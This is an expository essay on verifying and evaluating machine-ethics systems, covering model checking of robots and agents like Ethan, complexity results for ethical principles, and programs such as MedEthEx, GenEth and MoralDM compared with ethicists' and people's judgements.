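The builders of the smart home did not discover that it would leave people in a fire until they ran that case. A proof can cover cases that nobody thought to run. Most proofs about ethical programs use model checking, in which a computer examines every possible run of a modelled system.

### Searching every run

Suppose a model of the care robot has five states: waiting, offering the tablet, refused, calling the nurse and giving the tablet. The robot moves from waiting to offering. If the patient accepts, it gives her the tablet and goes back to waiting. If she refuses, it either offers again or calls the nurse, and if the nurse tells it to go ahead, it gives the tablet. The property to check is that the robot never gives the tablet when the patient's last answer was no.

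The model checker starts at "waiting" and follows every possible move, recording the patient's last answer. It finds this run: waiting, offering, refused, calling the nurse, giving. The last answer was no, so the run violates the property, and the checker prints it as a counterexample. The builder might change the program so that the nurse's approval only lets the robot offer the tablet again. After this change the checker finds no violation. Some runs never end, because the patient could go on refusing forever. The checker can still finish, because there are only a few combinations of state and last answer, and it can stop once every move leads to a combination it has already seen.

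A model may differ from the program it is supposed to describe. The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher reduce this risk with a checker that runs the agent's actual code. They still have to write a simplified program that represents the agent's surroundings.

### Choosing among bad plans

In 2016 Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster published a study of Ethan, a belief-desire-intention agent that they tried out on unmanned aircraft emergencies. Dennis and Fisher (2018) explain how it works in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. The designers assumed that ordinary operation was ethical by default, because engineers could test or verify it in advance. In an emergency the aircraft may need a planner that generates new manoeuvres, and planners are hard to verify, so Ethan judges the plans it proposes. Each plan comes with a list of the ethical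 principles it would break, such as "do not collide with people", "do not collide with aircraft" or one of the Rules of the Air. A policy, which can vary with the context, ranks the plans by the principles they break.

Suppose the engine fails and the planner proposes three landings. The first would hit people on a road, the second would hit a parked aircraft, and the third would only break a rule of the air. If the policy ranks hitting people as worst and breaking a rule as least bad, Ethan chooses the third. If the third becomes impossible, Ethan chooses the second.

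The team used model checking to verify that Ethan obeys its policy, meaning it selects a plan that breaks a principle only when every other available plan is worse. In an earlier paper, they had proved that their agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical one. This property depends on what the agent knows, so if the planner fails to list the people on the road, Ethan can choose to land there without violating it.

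Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, point out that this ranking is based on the plans' consequences, although it looks deontological. It also doesn't distinguish harm used as a means from other harm. Ethan would therefore treat the footbridge and switch cases alike if both plans were listed as killing one person.

### A person near a hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the same checker to a robot that tries to stop people from falling into a hole. Alan Winfield's group had already tried out this robot physically. The robot's "consequence engine" predicts the outcome of each available action, keeps the actions that are best for people, and from those keeps the ones that are best for the robot.

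The team first put the engine in a simulated grid of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk towards it. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because sometimes it lies between the robot and the person. They did prove that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that person, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen in.

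A second checker, which calculates probabilities, found that the first person never falls but the second falls about 72% of the time. The robot's first move always takes it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocks its way to the second person. The engine worked as intended, but the system as a whole usually let somebody fall. The 72% figure applies only to this crude grid, where the robot can cross the board in one step, and the physical trials gave very different results.

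Dennis and colleagues then verified the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. The checker covered all 65,536 resulting cases. In every case, the engine selects an action predicted to let the person fall into the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. It selects an action that sends the robot into the hole only if each alternative would do the same or would involve a fall or collision for the person.

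This result is more general than the one for the grid, but it depends on how many people the model includes. The engine adds up the scores of everyone affected. Winfield's group had suggested 4 points for a collision and 10 for a fall, and with those scores the engine would let one person fall (10 points) to avoid colliding with three others (12 points). The checker couldn't detect this, because no action in the test involved more than one human collision.

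### The cost of judging whole plans

The consequence engine looks only one action ahead. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't tell when an action will leave the robot with nothing but bad options. A robot that judged whole plans could avoid this, but some moral principles make plans much harder to judge than others. Lindner and colleagues proved how hard each one is:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
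|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | linear time |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not remove any harm from the outcome | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | no harm in the outcome helps to achieve the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and "no harm as a means" tests, its goals include something good and nothing bad, and the outcome is good overall | co-NP-complete |
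| Utilitarianism | no reachable outcome is better | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan avoids any harm in its outcome | PSPACE-complete |

Linear time means that a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check. For a co-NP-complete principle, a computer can quickly confirm that a plan is impermissible once it is given the right actions or effects to remove. However, no known method finds them quickly for every plan, and most computer scientists believe none exists. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder, since the robot must also consider plans other than the one it is judging.

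The difficulty is that the program may have to test removing every combination of actions in a plan. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can find a book. Either light alone is bright enough, so the program has to remove both to show that light was a means of finding the book. Removing every action at once doesn't always work either. If a robot presses a lamp's switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, whereas removing one changes it. A plan with ten actions has 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but a plan with forty has over a trillion. According to Lindner and colleagues, earlier programs for double effect did not account for this problem.

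Applying deontology takes little computation here because the programmer has already labelled each action as good, bad or neutral. A robot that had to work out for itself whether an action was a lie or a broken promise would need more computation.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines a wider range of problems, including following rules and learning virtues. One problem simplifies the task of a consequentialist machine by assuming that it can instantly look up the moral value of any plan. If the machine may perform only one action, it needs one look-up per available action. If it may combine actions, four actions give 15 possible sets, or 64 plans if the order matters. Ten actions give 1,023 sets and nearly ten million ordered plans. When actions can affect one another's value in any way, the machine has to look up every plan, because any plan it skips might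 be the best.

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This conclusion covers only machines that always find the best answer, even in the worst case, which people can't do either. Many of the results assume that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. A robot could use a plan that is nearly the best, but someone would have to decide how far below the best is acceptable, which is partly a moral question.

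Engineers can spend hours on model checking before a robot goes into use, and afterwards an agent like Ethan only has to rank a handful of plans. This helps when the robot must decide quickly. Dennis and Fisher note that a program advising a committee may have minutes to reason, while a robot preventing an accident has a fraction of a second. Designers can also save time by limiting the options the robot considers. A later version of the hole-guarding robot, for instance, simulated only a sample of its possible actions. But a guarantee that every other option is at least as bad then covers only that sample, and the robot may have missed a better option outside it.

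### Obligations that last over time

Some duties, such as remaining fair as new data arrive, can't be checked one decision at a time. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combine the operator for obligation with operators for "always" and "eventually". They state axioms about ethical AI systems and derive theorems from them. For example, they prove that a system that ever loses fairness will at some point be unethical. This follows from two axioms: a system that isn't fair is biased, and a biased system isn't ethical.

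Other theorems add little to the axioms. One states that a system with biased training will eventually be unbiased in use if it keeps learning, but an axiom already states that every system that keeps learning eventually becomes unbiased. Another axiom counts any system as ethical if it relies on a separate algorithm to explain its decisions, and a further one states that ethical systems are always fair. Together, these two axioms imply that adding such an algorithm makes any system fair forever, though Priya and Rao don't draw this conclusion.

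Priya and Rao also used an automated solver to check two sets of recorded decisions. One came from COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending, and the other from a system for approving loans. COMPAS failed three of five ethical properties and the loan system failed two. They say this was not full model checking and that they didn't examine how either system works internally.

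The way they connected the logic to the data is a more serious problem. Their symbol for "the system considers this person's sensitive attributes" is true whenever the defendant is African-American, whatever the software did with that information. Their symbol for "the system assesses this person" is true if the data record that the person reoffended. One property is meant to require assessments that don't use sensitive attributes, but with these definitions it requires every defendant who isn't African-American to have reoffended. In the loan data, "may appeal" is true of exactly the people whose applications were rejected, so the property that rejected applicants may appeal is true by definition. These checks are therefore poor evidence about whether either system was fair.

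### Verification during development

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, propose using formal properties throughout an AI system's development to shape both what it learns and what it does. So far they have built a small C program that compares two possible actions. Each ethical property has a priority. The program starts at the highest priority and prefers the action with fewer violations at the first level where the two differ. Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth violates the protection of life (priority 100) and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program prefers the lie without anyone having written an exception for lying to attackers. If the actions tie at every level, the program reports that it can't decide.

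Drechsler and Plump only propose the remaining steps, which are to turn the program's verdicts into training examples and add properties about time, for instance that a human must always authorise a dangerous action first. They report no trained model and no proof about the C program. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) present an algorithm that changes an agent's decision policy until it meets stated obligations, but they demonstrate it only on toy grid worlds and simplified versions of neural policies.

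The C program's list of properties also has unwelcome consequences. Non-discrimination is a hard rule that overrides every priority, so the code as printed would endanger someone's life rather than use even a slightly discriminatory criterion. The program also records danger to life only as yes or no, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a hundred. A proof that the code follows its specification would not reveal either problem, because the code does what the specification requires in both cases.

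### Who answers for the specification

Dennis and Fisher distinguish mistakes in programming a set of rules from mistakes in choosing rules that reflect people's values. A proof can rule out only the first kind. The smart home that kept its occupants inside during a fire, for example, was following its rules correctly. A proof about a program also can't show that its sensors are accurate. If the hole-guarding robot's camera misses a child, the robot may let her fall without violating any of the properties that Dennis and colleagues proved, because those properties concern what the robot believes and predicts.

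Defenders of formal methods accept this but reply that a written specification makes it clear who is responsible for what. Drechsler and Plump argue that two institutions could run the same program with different lists of priorities, which anyone could compare, whereas values learned from training data stay implicit. A hospital that ranks privacy below the prevention of serious harm would have to write that ranking down and defend it. A specification can also be traced to its sources. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), which covers the use of financial data in mental health research, draws its requirements from an ethics review, a data protection assessment, earlier research and the EU AI Act.

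The reply is convincing for priorities, which a hospital manager or a patient can read, but less so for the definitions they rely on. Many people would approve the properties that Priya and Rao state in words, but few would accept "is African-American" as the definition of "the system considers race". Still, they printed their definitions, so readers can find the mistake. To approve a specification, an ethics board would need engineers as well as ethicists to check every such definition against the data or sensors behind it.

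## Systems compared with the verdicts of ethicists

Ethicists can judge both a program's conclusions and the definitions it uses. Some researchers have asked ethicists to grade a program's reasoning, while others have given the same dilemmas to ethicists and a program and compared their answers.

### Comparing two dilemmas

Most of the programs in the previous sections derive a verdict from a principle. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) objects that ethical principles are too abstract to apply easily by formal deduction. Lawyers face a similar difficulty and often argue from earlier cases instead. Some medical ethicists have revived this method under its old name, casuistry. They compare a new problem with paradigm cases, in which the right answer is clear.

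McLaren and Ashley's *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995) describes Truth-Teller, a program that compares two dilemmas about telling the truth and writes a short essay on their similarities and differences. In one dilemma from a sample pair, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction his client needs. In the other, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months over the age limit.

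Someone first has to enter each case as a network of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons for each action. The program can draw on about 80 kinds of relationship and a hierarchy of reasons, with fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm at the top. It then works in four steps:

1. It aligns the reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the opposing teams are entitled to have the rules enforced. Both reasons fall under fairness, so they match. Terry's reason to set the children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case.
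2. It adjusts the strength of each reason by rules of thumb. The trust between lawyer and client strengthens Victor's reason, for example. The program also labels reasons as principled or unprincipled and as altruistic or selfish.
3. It selects the similarities and differences that would support an argument.
4. It turns the selection into prose.

The resulting essay gives reasons on both sides. Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth because his client trusts him. Terry has the stronger case because children may learn from his example, the team would gain little by keeping quiet, and all his reasons for honesty are altruistic. Victor also hopes that honesty will win him goodwill and future business, which the program counts against his case. This is odd, since an extra reason to tell the truth shouldn't weaken the case for telling it. The program doesn't seem to distinguish how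 admirable Victor's motives are from what he ought to do.

Five professional ethicists scored Truth-Teller's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases. The program doesn't reach verdicts, so the scores can't show whether it would judge a case correctly. But ethicists who disagree about whether Terry should report his player may still agree on whether a comparison has found the relevant differences, so this kind of grading can work on questions where checking a program's verdicts against theirs would fail.

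### Retrieving codes and precedents

McLaren and Ashley's next program, SIROCCO, helps engineers and students analyse problems in engineering ethics. A user describes the events of a case in chronological order, and the program retrieves past decisions and sections of ethics codes that may be relevant. The order can matter morally, because an engineer who promises confidentiality and then finds a dangerous defect is in a different position from one who finds the defect first and promises anyway.

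McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, explains the idea behind the retrieval. A principle such as "put public safety first" doesn't specify which facts trigger it, but experts often link it to particular facts when they decide a case. After many decisions, these links amount to a definition by examples, which philosophers call an extensional definition. If experts have repeatedly cited the safety principle in cases where a client told an engineer to keep quiet about a defect, the program can suggest it for a new case with similar events.

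McLaren tested SIROCCO against a version of itself without these links and against a program that searched the full text of the cases. SIROCCO did better than both at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant. The links were the only difference between the two versions of SIROCCO, so the improvement over the reduced version must have come from them. McLaren and Ashley also report in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* that the links improved accuracy. SIROCCO did worse than an ethics review board given the same task, and it leaves the verdict to the user, who has to build an argument from what it retrieves.

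### Learning a rule from duty scores

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson wanted programs that do reach verdicts. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their first, Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. A user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely this is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for everyone affected and recommends the action with the highest total. The team abandoned this approach because it could justify killing one person to save five.

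They turned to W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which has a different weakness. When duties conflict, Ross offers no procedure beyond intuition, so people can rationalise whatever they want to do. The team therefore collected cases on which ethicists agree and had a program find a rule that fits them.

The resulting program, MedEthEx, advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's quality of life) and respect for autonomy.

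Each action gets a score for each duty. On nonmaleficence, an action scores 2 if it will probably prevent severe harm, 1 if it will prevent some harm, 0 if it makes no difference, −1 if it will allow some harm, and −2 if it will allow severe harm. Beneficence is scored similarly. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if the health worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and 1 otherwise. A fully autonomous decision requires adequate understanding, with no outside pressure or inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

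The team trained the program on four cases. The table lists each action's scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column gives the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| Patient | Try again | Accept | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
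| Refuses a drug that would ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| Has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he is free of cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| Refuses safe surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, probably because of depression | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

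The program learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that is true of every positive example and false of every negative one. The four rows are the positive examples, and swapping the two actions in each row gives four negative ones. In outline, the program starts with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other, then narrows it until it excludes the negative examples but still covers the positive ones. The team chose this method over giving each duty a fixed weight because they thought weights could not express all the ways duties interact.

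Under the learned rule, one action is preferable to another if the differences between their scores meet at least one of these conditions:

1. autonomy is at least 3
2. nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
3. nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2
4. beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

To apply the rule to the cancer patient, the program subtracts the scores for accepting his refusal from those for trying again, which gives 2, 2, −2. The autonomy figure is too low for the first two conditions. The third holds, because 2 is at least 1 and −2 is at least −2, so trying again is preferable. The program also subtracts the other way, which gives −2, −2, 2. These figures meet none of the conditions, so accepting is not preferable.

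In ordinary language, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Smaller losses of benefit don't justify another attempt. Anderson and colleagues saw this as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good.

### How much the four cases prove

The scoring system allows three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit and two levels of autonomy, which makes 18 possible cases. According to the Andersons, the rule also gave the correct answer in the 14 cases that the program had not seen.

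Most of those answers follow from the training cases by common sense, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. If a health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one with less at stake, which settles eight further cases. Similar reasoning from the other three training cases settles four more. In the remaining two cases, a decision that isn't fully autonomous would allow some or severe harm, but without the patient missing out on any improvement in quality of life. The rule recommends trying again in both, as most people would.

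The standard of correctness was also narrow, because the team took the right answers from one book, by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from their own ethicist, whose views they described as reflecting a general consensus. The rule's success on the 14 cases therefore shows that it extends those views consistently, but not that other ethicists share them.

Like the programs that work on prepared descriptions of dilemmas, MedEthEx leaves much of the moral judgement to the person who enters the case. Suppose a doctor thinks that the cancer patient's denial is his own way of facing death and counts his refusal as fully autonomous. The score for accepting it rises from 1 to 2, and the difference for autonomy becomes −3. None of the conditions for trying again now holds, so the program recommends accepting the refusal. Its interface asks users questions and converts their answers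 into scores, which should make scoring more consistent, but the doctor still has to decide whether the patient's state of mind undermines his autonomy.

Although it used only four cases, the demonstration achieved the team's aim of showing that a program could find a usable rule for balancing duties in a limited area. Anyone who rejects the rule can examine its conditions and trace each to a training case. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues later used machine learning in an advisory algorithm for a range of dilemmas in medical institutions.

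### From adviser to robot

The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medication. When a patient refuses, EthEl must decide whether to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. The Andersons treated notifying as equivalent to trying again.

The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could result from missing it, and how many hours until that harm occurs, along with the drug's greatest benefit and how long until it is lost. The system adjusts the duty scores as time passes. Suppose that missing a dose would cause severe harm after four hours, that the scores change evenly, and that the refusal counts as less than fully autonomous. The difference on nonmaleficence grows from 0 to 4 over those four hours, so the third condition for notifying is met after about an hour. If missing the dose would cause no harm but lose a large benefit,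 the fourth condition is met after about three hours. If the benefit is small, the difference never exceeds 2 and the system leaves the patient alone.

The Andersons installed a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) also imagine a more capable EthEl in a home for the elderly, which would use the principle to rank all its possible tasks, including charging its battery. For example, it would interrupt its visits to residents to fetch a nurse for someone in distress. The principle would thus forbid certain acts and also give the robot reasons to help people.

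### Finding the duties as well as the rule

In MedEthEx, the team chose the duties and the range of scores in advance. GenEth, their later program, starts with no duties and builds a list through a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, the better action and the features that make it better. When two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then change a verdict, add a feature or widen a range of scores.

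In one session, the Andersons used GenEth to reconstruct the rule for medication reminders. The first case involved a patient who would be harmed by missing a dose, so the program proposed a duty to minimise harm. In the second case, the drug offered only a little comfort and the right action was not to notify anyone. Benefit alone could not account for this, so the program prompted the ethicist for another feature, and the ethicist added respect for autonomy. A third case had the same scores as the second but a much larger benefit, and notifying was right. The ethicist resolved the contradiction by widening the range for benefit from ±1 to ±2. Later, a case in which the patient didn't respond at all led to a new duty to maximise interaction.

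This method makes the ethicist explain why two apparently similar cases differ, but GenEth guarantees consistency only with the cases it has received. In one example from Anderson and Anderson's paper, GenEth used six cases to learn a rule for when a car should take control from its driver. Under the rule, an action is preferable to another if it meets any of five conditions. One condition is that the action does better at staying in lane, and another is that it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose the car can avoid a child only by taking control and leaving its lane. Taking control meets the harm condition and leaving the driver in control meets the lane condition, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything a driving system might face and expect further cases to refine the rule.

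### The ethical Turing test

Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by its answers, without first defining intelligence. In 2000, Colin Allen and two colleagues suggested a moral version of this test, in which a judge compares a machine's conduct with a human's. Researchers later rated language models against an ethicist in a similar way. The Andersons thought ordinary human conduct was too low a standard, so they compared GenEth's answers with ethicists' answers.

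Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the GenEth project, each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) agreed with the system's. The project's ethicist agreed every time, and the other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers (about 85%).

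It was reasonable to include the training cases. The outside ethicists had not supplied those verdicts, so the ethicists' answers help to show whether the project's "consensus" is real. But only the other 40% of the questions, about eleven across the four areas, provide evidence about how well GenEth handles new problems.

Anderson and Anderson report that all five ethicists agreed with the system on 17 questions and that a majority did so on the other 11. They take this as evidence of a consensus on all 28. Those 11 questions drew 17 dissenting answers, with never more than two on any question, so two ethicists must have dissented on six questions and one on the other five. The project's own ethicist never dissented. The evidence of consensus therefore seems weaker on those six questions, where the four outside ethicists were evenly split and the project's ethicist supplied the majority.

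The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment. The team had built MedEthEx for this dilemma and had assumed that ethicists agreed about it. Anderson and Anderson reply that this area is ethically sensitive and that an autonomous system is less likely to operate in it. The ethicists agreed more clearly in the other three areas, which Anderson and Anderson consider better suited to machines.

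### Whether expert intuitions are evidence

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, a 2018 AIES conference paper, Hooker and Kim, who later developed the generalisation principle with Donaldson, object to using intuitions as the standard at all. They accept that intuition may have a place in moral reasoning, but argue that it is not itself an argument. An ethicist who feels that a nurse should accept a refusal has not given a reason for accepting it, and a rule that fits many such feelings doesn't supply one either.

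Ross would have rejected this demand, because he held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics, as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. On this view, a rule gains support by fitting the convictions, and a conviction can be revised if it conflicts with a rule that fits the others well. The Andersons took a similar approach, citing John Rawls's method of going back and forth between principles and cases. The analogy with perception is only partial, because scientists can often check an observation with an independent instrument, while ethicists can check a conviction only against other moral beliefs and arguments.

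Hooker and Kim also argue that intuitions are unreliable. Experiments have found that morally irrelevant features of a situation can influence them, and Hooker and Kim claim that professionals' intuitions are not significantly different from other people's. Their evidence for the second claim is weak. As their footnote explains, the review they cite covers research on whether ethicists behave as their beliefs require, not direct studies of their intuitions. An ethicist could judge cases well and still fail to act on her judgements.

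Hooker and Kim's example of a medication reminder is more persuasive. The Andersons score notifying the overseer as a violation of the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying someone doesn't stop the patient from doing anything he plans to do. In their view, it would violate his autonomy only if it led to a restriction, such as the loss of privileges he meant to use, and he hadn't given informed consent on admission. Many patients would probably disagree, since they want control over who learns about their treatment. GenEth can't settle this dispute about what autonomy is, because it learns from scores that already depend on an answer.

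Hooker and Kim also object that the scores the Andersons' system needs would depend on how many people benefit. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by falsely testifying against an innocent manager and sending her to prison. To forbid this, they argue, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough with only one shareholder. This assumes that the system adds up the scores, which it doesn't. In MedEthEx, a large enough difference in autonomy decides the matter whatever the other scores are. A program could learn a similar condition to protect the manager if its training cases included some like hers.

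### Agreement where experts differ

The Andersons' main reply is that they use only cases on which ethicists agree. They expect agreement to be common where autonomous systems are likely to work, because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. The Andersons think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have reached no consensus. Other researchers have trained systems on the public's verdicts, but the Andersons consider ordinary people poorer judges of dilemmas than those who have thought about ethics for years.

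Hooker and Kim answer that doing nothing is also a choice. Robots designed to stop and consult their overseers face the same difficulty. This objection limits the Andersons' reply but doesn't defeat it, because a hospital could settle disputed cases in advance with a policy that patients know about, without claiming that ethicists have found the right answer. The Andersons also hope that machine ethics will help to advance ethical theory, and the restriction to agreed cases conflicts with that hope. A program that learns only from settled cases may produce a rule that nobody had written down, but its verdicts on disputed cases have not been tested against any agreed answer.

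On disputed questions, the rate of agreement also depends on how much the ethicists agree with one another. GenEth gave the majority's answer to all 28 questions. If each question had two possible answers, no other set of answers could have matched the five ethicists more often, so the 12% disagreement reflects the ethicists' disagreements with one another. On the six questions that divided the outside ethicists equally, GenEth would have matched two of the four whichever answer it gave.

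A more useful test for such questions would be whether a program can detect that experts disagree. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2006 that an ethical adviser could pass difficult decisions to its user. MedEthEx's learned rule never passes on a decision within the dilemma it covers, because it selects one action in each of the 18 possible cases. A program trained on each ethicist's answers, instead of one agreed verdict, could at least report how much they disagreed.

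## Models of human moral psychology compared with people's answers

A rule like GenEth's can match an ethicist's verdicts without resembling the ethicist's mental processes. Some researchers also want their models to resemble human mental processes, so they model how ordinary people reach moral judgements, including the part motives and emotions play. They test a model by checking whether it gives the same answers as participants in psychological experiments.

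### Sacred values in MoralDM

In 1999 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about a convoy taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending the convoy to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended to leave the convoy on its course.

Psychologists explain such answers by sacred values, which people refuse to trade against anything else. A person with a sacred value against causing death thinks mainly about what she would be doing, and the numbers matter less to her. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *MoralDM*, describe a program that imitates this. It works in five steps:

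1. A language program turns a simplified English version of the dilemma into logical formulas, with a person choosing between possible readings.
2. The program adds up lives saved and subtracts deaths. Diverting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing scores −900.
3. It checks whether an option violates a sacred value of the culture being modelled. If so, it raises a number called k, which lies between 0 and 1. The higher k is, the further apart two scores must be before the program treats the difference as large.
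4. If no sacred value is involved, or the difference is large, the program picks the option with the higher score. Otherwise it picks the option that doesn't violate the sacred value.
5. Meanwhile, another part of the program compares the dilemma with solved cases that have a similar structure and copies the choice that most of them support. If the rules and the analogy disagree, the rules win. If the rules give no answer, the program uses the analogy.

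MoralDM represents a motive as a stored rule that changes a number. It does not model emotions, although people often react angrily when someone challenges their sacred values.

The team's other paper of that year, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008), defines two scores A and B as close if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|). For the convoy, k starts at 0 and the sacred value raises it to 1. According to the team, 900 and −900 are then close, so the program leaves the convoy alone. But those scores differ by 1,800, and the limit when k is 1 is 900, so under the printed rule the program should divert the convoy. Perhaps the software ignores the minus sign, which would make the scores equal. They would then be close for any value of k, and raising k would make no difference.

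The worked example also makes k less flexible than it might seem. Whenever doing nothing scores exactly the opposite of acting, k starts at 0 and a sacred value raises it to 1, whether the convoy could save 1,000 people or a million. Psychologists found a weaker effect, in which sacred values make people less sensitive to numbers.

### How hard MoralDM's tests were

Dehghani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of participants. MoralDM was correct in 15 of 16 scenarios: all four from an experiment by Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich, and 11 of the 12 from Ritov and Baron's. On those 12, the rules alone gave 8 correct answers and analogy alone gave 11. For example, the program had no rule making Israeli land a sacred value for Israelis, so its rules failed on a scenario about settlements, but it answered correctly by analogy with cases such as one about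 a nature preserve.

The team described k as the model's one degree of freedom, but they also had to choose a list of sacred values, a threshold for similarity between cases, and adjustments to k for the way an act causes harm. The two papers describe one of those adjustments in opposite ways. In one, the program becomes more sensitive to numbers when the harm is indirect, and in the other it becomes less sensitive. The language program was meant to stop the researchers from tailoring their descriptions of cases to the model, but it could not translate 8 of the 12 scenarios, so they encoded those by hand.

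A more serious problem emerged when Blass and Forbus (2015) extended the program in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* and tested it on eight dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich. They excluded their other dilemmas partly because the correct answer was always "do nothing", so a system could do well by chance. If the excluded dilemmas included Ritov and Baron's, as seems likely, a program that always did nothing would have scored 12 out of 12, one more than MoralDM. The analogies would have been easy too, because for each scenario the program could consult the other 11 with their answers, and copying any of those answers would have been correct.

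Blass and Forbus's eight dilemmas form four matched pairs. In both dilemmas of one pair, a bomb is about to kill nine restaurant guests. In the first, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the second, someone could throw a guest onto the bomb. Participants generally accepted the first act and rejected the second, so a program that always does nothing would fail half the test.

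The new version merges similar solved cases into a generalisation, in which facts that most of the cases share count for more than details such as the bomb or the trolley. When it could draw on all seven other cases, it answered every dilemma correctly, while the 2008 method had reached at most 75%.

This was a better test, but hand-written rules had already worked out whether each death was a means of saving the others, and each solved case came with a justification that used this fact. The program also rejected any analogy that contradicted its stored facts about the new case, so, as Blass and Forbus acknowledge, it could fail to answer but could not answer wrongly. The experiment therefore shows that the program can find the right precedent among misleading ones, but not that it could discover for itself that using someone as a means matters. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary.

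### Feelings that compete for attention in LIDA

MoralDM has rules about what people hold sacred but does not model their feelings. In 2010, Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen proposed a way for feelings to affect moral decisions in LIDA, a cognitive architecture (a general computer model of the mind).

LIDA repeats a short cycle. Perception activates nodes in a network, including nodes for feelings, whose activation represents the strength of the feeling. Small processes group related material into coalitions, which compete for attention. A coalition with strong feelings attached is more likely to win. LIDA then broadcasts the winning coalition's content to its other parts, which use it to learn and to select an action. The design follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness, but LIDA's designers claim only that it performs some of the functions of consciousness,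 not that it has experiences.

Suppose a care robot built this way offers a patient her tablet, and she winces and refuses. The wince activates a node for distress, so a coalition about her pain may beat one about the medication schedule. The robot then notices the pain and deals with it first. For slower decisions, one process proposes an action and others can object to it. A moral rule can enter as an objection, such as "she has refused". In 2015 Tamas Madl and Franklin proposed that the agent should apply a stored rule where one fits and fall back on its feelings where none does. The agent would then rely on feelings in the cases its programmers had not foreseen, and nobody has checked whether feelings give good guidance in those cases.

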